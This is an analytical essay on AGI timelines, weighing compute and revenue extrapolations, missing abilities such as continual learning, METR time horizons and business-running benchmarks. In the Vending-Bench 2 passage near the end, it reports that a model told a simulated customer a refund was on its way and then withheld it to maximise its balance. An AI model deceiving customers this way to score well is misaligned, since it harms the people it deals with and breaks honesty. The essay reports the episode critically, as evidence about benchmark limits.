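The lowest number in the table, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. They estimate that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, which would still leave it about a thousand times less cost-efficient. AGI would then be cheap enough only if its software needed about a thousand times less computation than the brain does. They give an 80% chance that it will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more. If this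 uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of needing at least a thousand times less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

Other estimates of the brain's computing speed are far lower. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, at least 100,000 times less. If he is right, the computers of 2023 were already about as cost-efficient as a brain, and the chance of affordable AGI under the same bell curve rises from about 17% to 74%. But the product of all ten numbers rises only to about 2%, because the other nine still keep it low.

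Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, and they reply to two objections. The first is that a world that meets one condition is more likely to meet the next. They answer that their numbers already allow for this. For example, they assume that a world on the way to transformative AGI will build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023 did, and will run a higher risk of war.

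Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the events depend strongly on each other, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. Estimating the fifth number means imagining a world that already has the algorithms, the fast learning, the low running costs and the robots, and asking how hard it would be to make more chips there. It is easy to think about the present world instead, and small errors of this kind compound. If the true chance of failure at every step after the first is half the paper's estimate, the result is 9% instead of 0.4%.

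The other objection is that the list may leave out alternative routes. They answer that their steps are generic and do not assume any particular algorithm. But the list treats failure at any step as failure of the whole, even though success at one step could make up for trouble at another. An AI that learned more slowly than a person could still become a good engineer if thousands of copies practised at once, and it might then help design the robots. Very efficient algorithms would both make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needed.

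Events since 2023 affect the estimates for several of the ten conditions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the 60% estimate for the algorithms look low, though it is a success in only one field. The 40% estimate for fast learning was based on the years of practice, with feedback at each stage, that people need to learn many skills. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has since made such practice much faster for skills that a program can check, but it helps less with skills that an AI must practise in the real world, in real time.

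A commenter on Newman's essay estimated that running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, each for a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year. That is less than $4 an hour per copy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not do all of anyone's job, and an AI that can may be much more expensive. The supply of chips has grown quickly. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

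Robots have made less progress. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview from November, that Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. That would be modest progress 16 years before the deadline for a milestone that requires robots good and cheap enough to do nearly all physical work.

### Extrapolating the money

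Erdil's own forecast covers remote work, the jobs people can do from home, and excludes robots. In April 2025 he, a former researcher at the research group Epoch AI who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until this work is fully automated, with a 30% chance of its happening within ten. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same year, he specified that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu, who appeared with him, would have shortened Erdil's timelines by about five years, or 20%.

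Erdil argued that people who expect AGI within a few years are extrapolating some trend without saying which. No benchmark measured how much remote work AI could do, and the share of American income going to workers was changing so slowly that full automation looked a century away. He chose to extrapolate NVIDIA's revenue because the company publishes it every quarter and it includes sales to all kinds of AI chip buyers.

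Erdil assumed that full automation would arrive when revenue matched the world's annual wages for jobs that people can do from home. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion, then reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

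If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil preferred a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice in the following 25 years.

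NVIDIA's revenue has so far grown faster in 2026 than on Erdil's slowest path. Its latest quarter comes to $463 billion annualized, $78 billion more than the quarter before. That increase is almost four times the one Erdil had observed. Revenue has roughly kept up with his fastest path, which reached $20 trillion in 2032 or 2033. Starting from the latest quarter, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032 if it kept growing at the past year's rate of 103%, in the early 2040s if growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, and in the late 2080s if annualized revenue rose by $78 billion each quarter.

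The first and last of these dates are more than half a century apart, though all three are projected from the same starting revenue. The data show that the slowdown Erdil expected had not begun by October 2026, but not when it will begin. Growth is certain to slow at some point, because at 103% a year NVIDIA's revenue would exceed world economic output by the mid-2030s, unless AI had made the economy much larger. A slow timeline requires the slowdown to begin well before revenue reaches $20 trillion.

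NVIDIA's revenue also measures what companies spend on AI, not the work AI does for them, so it would keep rising for a while if investors were too optimistic. Lifland and colleagues look instead at the revenue of the leading AI developer, which comes from customers who pay to use the models. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected that growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold. They used the revenue trend to forecast the Automated Coder, a much earlier milestone than the end of remote work, and got about the same early date as with their other methods. So extrapolating revenue does not in itself favour a long delay. The forecast depends on whose revenue one uses, how much revenue one takes to indicate the milestone, and when growth slows.

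Erdil's second argument was about computing power. He expected AI to lose its advantage in speed and cost as it took on the things people do best. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at work such as researching a question online. He therefore assumed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computing as remote workers' brains do now. As a rough marker, he asked when AI chips would do more computing than all human brains combined.

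By his figures, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 did about as much computing as four million human brains. Capacity would have to double eleven times to match all eight billion. He thought that in 20 years, with present trends in the price of computing and $10 trillion of spending a year, it would be about ten times that level. But if capacity doubled every year, it would match all the brains around the end of 2035, slightly too early for a slow timeline. Like the argument from revenue, this one leads to a long delay only if growth slows.

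According to Patel, Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, five years earlier than his essay implied only 19 months before. If "full automation" now includes physical work, the change is even larger. Erdil also puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Most of that chance depends on whether AI can speed up AI research without many more chips, which he thinks has a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. His forecast now resembles the last row of the breakthrough table, with a real chance of AGI very soon but a median that is still a slow timeline.

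### The right direction at a slower speed

Williams disagrees with the short-timeline camp less than Erdil did in 2025. As he describes it, the camp predicts that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will radically change the world very soon afterwards. Williams agrees with the direction of each prediction, but suspects that self-improvement will be slower than the camp expects, that superhuman AI will be more uneven and less powerful, and that the changes it brings will be more gradual.

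One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years needs very good evidence. This is sensible, but only as a starting point. Suppose someone gives the fast forecasts a 2% chance of being right, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the forecasts are right as if they are wrong. The chance should rise to 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise it to 67%. A sceptic who started at 2% in 2022 and is still there has to explain why the progress since then was not evidence of this kind.

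The argument is also stronger against a rapid transformation of the world than against AGI itself, which could arrive years before it changes the economy much. Williams does not think this or any other sceptical argument he knows of is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the fast forecasts may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

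## Do today's models lack something that current methods cannot supply?

Many AI researchers believe that AGI needs at least one more breakthrough. In March 2025, AAAI, a large society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% were North American. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and fewer than a third chose robotics and other physical AI, so the number who answered the AGI question may be well below 475.

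The question was only about whether scaling would be enough. A researcher who thought AGI needed one modest change to training could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who expected another century of work. Some people still treat the result as evidence that AGI is far away. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, for example, lists experts' doubts about scaling alongside the claim that the missing discoveries could easily take many decades. Yet the robotics chapter of the report containing this result finds no intrinsic obstacle to physical agents as capable as people. The report's panel also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so some respondents may not have counted today's heavy use of reinforcement learning as a current approach.

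Whether a missing ability means a long wait for AGI depends on how hard it is to supply. The missing abilities sceptics most often name are continual learning, learning from few examples, generalising far beyond the training data, modelling the physical world, and original insight.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. A new employee improves at the job for months, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after release, and it doesn't retain what it learns in one conversation for the next unless that information is saved. A company could keep training the model on each day's work, but training on new material tends to damage what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

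The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made the lack of continual learning the best-known argument for a longer wait for AGI. In June 2025 he called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

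Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as learning. An agent can write notes to a file and read them later. When its context window (the text it can take into account at once) fills up, it can also write a summary and continue from that, which is called compaction. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that such methods would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but also reported that some models used notes badly. Given a note about apples, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up, while Claude ignored it when it was irrelevant.

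These methods can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games tripled, with no change to its parameters, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction.

Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a design closer to the brain, thinks notes can never replace changes to the parameters. In his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a model trained to imitate people can produce what a person would say now, but that ten years of studying a subject changes a person's brain. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a learner will know after a million steps of learning is to run those steps, and a network with fixed parameters cannot do that inside its context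 window. A program could gather new data and keep updating the parameters, but then the program would be doing the continual learning, and the model would not have learned to do it by imitation. Byrnes leaves open in the post whether such a program would work.

His argument is strongest for long periods. Someone who reads 50,000 words each working day gets through ten million in 200 days. That is ten times what a context window of a million words could hold, and a summary short enough to fit would lose most of the detail. His argument is weaker for jobs that take a few days, because notes can hold what the model needs to remember. Companies also release new models every few months, and each can be trained on data from the previous one's use. This is a form of continual learning, though it is slow and centralised and does little for an individual customer.

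Researchers are working on the faster kind. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating parameters may be closer to working than most people assume. It is hard to tell whether a system has absorbed a fact or only stored it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) introduces a test for this, ImprintBench, which covers skills such as dropping outdated beliefs and using a new fact when it is only indirectly relevant. For example, a system that has absorbed the news that a colleague has moved to Lisbon should stop suggesting her for lunch in Berlin. So far, Douglas's prediction looks much better for learning through notes than for learning through parameter updates.

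### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas a language model is trained on trillions of words before it is useful. Training changes a model's parameters only slightly after each example, so the model usually needs many examples to learn something.

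Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver plays simple games without being told the rules or even the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

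Models have caught up quickly on these tests. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

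The best systems learn a new game much as a careful person would. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to consult later. Nobody trains its parameters on the test games.

These results do not show that training has become efficient, because each of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Still, for predicting when AGI will arrive, the amount of training data a model needs hardly matters, provided that it can then learn a new job quickly.

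Patel doubted that current methods could supply what models lack. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that companies were paying for expert demonstrations and custom-built practice environments to teach models one skill after another, which would be unnecessary if the models learned as people do. He thought robotics showed this most clearly. People can do useful work with a remote-controlled robot after very little practice, so the hardware is good enough, yet companies were collecting data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes. He then expected AGI within a decade or two, but has since revised that forecast. Results on ARC-AGI-3 answer his objection for small games, but not for physical tasks such as picking up dishes.

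ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It regards each test as a measure of what still separates AI from that standard, and builds a new one when models catch up. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but it means there will be an unsolved ARC test for as long as anyone can think of one, so the existence of a new one will not be evidence that AGI is far off.

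### Unfamiliar problems and the physical world

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, made one of the most detailed cases against language models in March 2025. In *A Bear Case*, he suggested that a model can solve only problems that closely resemble something in its training data, and that people overestimate how widely models generalise because they have a poor idea of what that data contains. If so, a model can do one task brilliantly and fail at another that any person would find just as easy.

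Ruthenis's favourite evidence is trick questions. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father has died and a surgeon says "I can't operate on him, he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When someone rewrites the riddle so that the surgeon is plainly the father, models have often still answered that the surgeon is the mother. Ruthenis accepts that the next model may fix any particular mistake, but in 2025 he kept finding new ones.

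He also predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond tasks whose results are easy to check. ARC-AGI-3 counts against his picture of scattered points, since its games are meant to be unlike anything in the training data. But it is only weak evidence against this prediction, because a player soon finds out whether a move has worked. Testing the prediction requires tasks whose results are harder to check.

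A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks language models will not acquire an adequate one, and in 2026 he bet $1.03 billion on a different approach, according to the blogger auryth's *Beyond scaling*. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related argument to Patel in September 2025, saying that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen.

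This difference might matter, according to AAAI's chapter on robotics, because a system that only reads text or watches video mostly learns which things go together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. A toddler who keeps pushing cups off a table, for example, is running experiments. But the chapter says a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and an agent that writes and runs code can experiment too.

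GPT-6 Astra did something much like this in the ARC games. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. So it is hard to argue that language models cannot build world models at all. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen. Each is a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, and nothing in it spills or breaks. If models continue to understand physical objects poorly, that will delay useful robots more than it delays AGI, which only has to do cognitive work.

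LeCun's view is also a weaker argument for a slow timeline than it sounds. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, just not language models. In that case, much of what companies have learned about training large networks would still be useful, as would nearly all their chips.

### What did Karpathy get wrong?

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take another decade, meaning agents that one could hire like an employee or an intern. He said agents lacked several things, including continual learning. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new coding agents to powerful alien tools.

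Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers could leave to work alone on substantial projects. As far as he could tell, the companies had achieved this with more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning, without any progress on continual learning or world models.

To argue that a missing ability will hold AI back, one has to show both that models lack it and that some important job requires it. Models may still lack the ability to learn as an employee does, but in late 2025 coding agents proved able to do much of the work of programming without it.

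People have been wrong before about which tasks require general intelligence. In the 1970s, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Since chess turned out not to require general intelligence, Deep Blue's victory was not a sign that AGI was close.

Such reversals shrink the set of jobs that might require the missing ability, but they don't refute the idea that one exists. If the set keeps shrinking, the ability will eventually stop mattering for AGI, even if no model ever acquires it. Some jobs may need it, however, and those would be the last to be automated. Sceptics can make their position testable by naming such jobs in advance. Ruthenis tried this, and commenters on his essay raised opposite objections. One said that anything able to pass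 his tests, which included completing a Pokémon game in one attempt, would practically be AGI already. Another asked why Pokémon would require AGI. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, which suggests that the second reader was right.

### Does a proof require insight?

Original insight is the hardest of these abilities to define. Ruthenis admits that he cannot say precisely what he means by innovation, only that language models seem to be bad at it. Mathematics is the best available test because many clever people have failed to solve its famous open problems, so a model cannot look up the answers.

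AI has done extremely well on this test in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding them took only about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

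The broadest evidence is a count by the LessWrong writer djbinder. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This does not support the sceptical explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may need more patience than insight.

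Automatic proof checking only partly explains how models find proofs. Because a program can check a proof, a model can make a huge number of attempts and keep whichever one works. But if a proof has 200 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that finds the proof must be very good at judging which directions are promising, an ability we would call insight in a person. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly observed that an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to have turned up through brute force.

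Automatic checking matters more for catching the model's mistakes. In August, a contributor to Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. In October, the company posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Mathematicians can tolerate a 91% failure rate if a program rejects the bad proofs. A chief executive could not tolerate that rate in business strategies, because no program could pick out the good ones beforehand.

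People also chose the problems. A ranking of well-known open problems can only measure how well AI answers questions that people have already asked, and asking good questions takes skill. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of the problems Erdős posed, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that AI is now using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". This would be less concerning if AI were as good at posing fruitful problems as it is at solving them.

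Inventing a new concept may be harder still. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 was valuable mainly because it gave engineers a new way to think about messages and noise, and its full value took years to become clear. Companies cannot easily train a model to invent concepts, because no program can check whether a new concept is valuable. But hard proofs often require new concepts, so a model that keeps finding such proofs may get better at inventing concepts even if no one rewards it for that directly.

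In March 2025 Ruthenis did not expect language models to "solve" mathematics, and wrote that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. By that autumn, before the big results, he had changed his mind, and argued in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* that language models could automate formal mathematics without new ideas, because they can draw on far more known theorems and tricks than any person can remember. He deserves credit for saying so beforehand, but it also means that success in mathematics is no longer strong evidence against his view. He put 80% on language models being unable either to become AGI or to automate research into better language models.

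Even so, Ruthenis expects AGI fairly soon. He thinks few pieces are missing, and called a wait of more than ten years for a better approach implausibly long. This may be overconfident, since he also says that theoretical breakthroughs seem to come at random, at a constant average rate. If the average wait is five years, there is a 14% chance of waiting more than ten. But that is too low a chance to make AGI after 2036 the expected outcome. For that, several abilities would have to be missing, or one would have to be much harder to find than he thinks.

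## How far does success on tests carry over to messy work?

A computer can check a proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Much other work is messy, with unclear goals, slow results, and no program that can tell whether it was done well. A manager who hires the wrong person may not notice for a year, and will never find out how the other candidate would have done. AGI has to do this kind of work too, so how long it takes to arrive depends heavily on how much of AI's progress on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones.

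### Why checkable work improves first

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. If a program can grade the answers, a company can run 10,000 attempts overnight and train the model on the 100 that succeed. If the task is to write a business plan that takes a year to test, getting 100 successes would require running 10,000 businesses for a year. The company could have people or another model grade the plans instead, but training would then reward whatever gets a high grade, which may be only a confident tone.

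Wiblin reports that METR and many others think the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest is the density of feedback, meaning how often one can tell whether an attempt is going well. Companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill, because programmers are expensive and better coding models help them do their own research. Some of coding's lead over other skills may therefore come from effort that companies could redirect.

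Practice at coding might teach a model general habits that also help with a marketing plan, such as splitting a problem into parts or giving up on a bad approach. Or it might teach the model mostly about code. Wiblin counts the nature of the gap between tests and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He thinks some messy parts of AI research could lag behind software engineering by many years.

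Suppose a hypothetical model has a time horizon of 40 hours on clean tasks and 24 minutes on messy ones, a hundredfold gap. Its messy horizon will reach 40 hours in a little over two years if it doubles every 4 months, but in ten years if it doubles every 18 months. Even a very large gap therefore causes only a short delay, so a slow timeline also requires ability at messy work to grow much more slowly.

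### A ruler that is too short

The best-known measure of progress on checkable work is METR's time horizon. For most tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the human time is the geometric mean of people's successful attempts. Each model tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The curve that METR fits to the results has the form

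chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It does expect them to grow at a similar rate. If the 99% horizon in this example doubled every four months, it would take about two and a half years to reach 40 hours.

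METR has had trouble making tasks long enough for the best models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

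The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

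The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early progress was therefore unusually easy, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so this finding gives no reason to expect a slowdown now.

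METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. For most tasks in the new set, the time a person would take is an estimate.

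### The same agents at the office

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had given figures for the work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

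Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. That code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of automatic checks cannot be the only reason agents struggle with real work. OpenAI's researchers evidently still find the agents worth using, since some use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

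The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the usual forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares what agents do inside OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks imply they can do. For the benchmark estimate, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into a METR time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. Faisal gives Naam's real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and says the gap has roughly tripled since June.

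Fitting METR's curve to only OpenAI's two success rates for October also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. Doing the same for March shows how the horizon has changed. The second row of the table repeats the calculation assuming that a fifth of the tasks are impossible.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
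|---|---|---|
| Every task is possible | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
| A fifth are impossible, and only the rest count | 1 hour 12 minutes to 4 hours 8 minutes | 19 to 44 minutes |

In the first row, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months, roughly the rate that produced a ten-year delay in the made-up example. But the 50% horizon doubles every five months. Naam's case for slow progress is therefore much stronger for work that must succeed 80% of the time than for work that can fail half the time.

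Naam considers the objection that some tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information given, and an agent that fails at these is no worse than a person. If a fifth of the tasks are like this, the 80% horizon doubles every six months instead of every 19, and the 50% horizon doubles about every four months, close to METR's rate. A fifth is only a guess, and both estimates extend a curve well beyond the two points it is based on. Still, a modest change in assumptions removes the slow growth. The gap is less sensitive to this assumption, since a horizon of 44 minutes would still be about a twelfth of what the benchmarks imply.

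Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in whose working time is counted. METR times people who are new to the code, whereas an OpenAI researcher who estimates that a job would take two hours probably has an experienced colleague in mind. Naam's benchmark figures are also conversions from another scale rather than measured horizons, and he acknowledges the objection that the index may be the wrong starting point.

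The choice of tasks could bias the results in either direction. Researchers probably keep tasks for themselves when they expect agents to fail, which makes the agents look better than they are. But as agents improve, people give them harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

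Naam is right that a time horizon of a working week does not mean an agent can do a week of ordinary office work unsupervised. He also claims that real ability is growing far more slowly than the charts suggest, but that depends on which success rate is used and how many of the failed tasks were possible at all.

### From a task to a job

OpenAI's test GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations from nursing to law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the human in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 did so in 83%. Because people judged this work, the rise is good evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a machine can mark.

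A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and ends when the model submits a document. An accountant also has to notice when a client has forgotten to mention a second bank account, and remember next spring what the client said about it.

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI can run businesses, tries to include this kind of work. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers are dishonest, and some deliveries arrive late. The score is the money left at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

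Higher scores did not always come from better management. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and a simulated customer cannot sue or leave a bad review. A real shopkeeper who behaved this way might do well for a year and badly after that. Even a test of a whole job can leave out the slow consequences that make the job messy.

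Real customers exposed other weaknesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Newer models did better later that year, but when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar setup in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give its stock away. A model may make a poor shopkeeper simply because it was trained to be helpful, and more suitable training might fix that.

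Andon Labs has since put AI managers in charge of a real shop and a real café, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July 2026, Wiblin still judged that AI struggled to run a business. These trials are hard to interpret because there are so few of them. One café can fail because of its location, and many cafés with human managers fail too. A fair comparison would require dozens of similar businesses, some run by AI and others by people, and would take a few years. The models tested would be obsolete by then.

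### Right nearly every time

A manager can leave a worker alone only if the worker seldom makes serious mistakes, and an average test score gives little information about that. Suppose two models each answer 96% of a set of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same 4%, so its manager can learn to give those questions to somebody else. The second has a 4% chance of failing on any question, however easy, so nobody can tell in advance which of its answers need checking. It will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 82% of the time.

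Self-driving cars are the standard example of how long reliability can take. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Waymo, which started as a Google project in 2009, did not open rides without a human driver to the general public in Phoenix until 2020. By February 2026, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, though many of its cars had stopped in the road two months earlier when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco.

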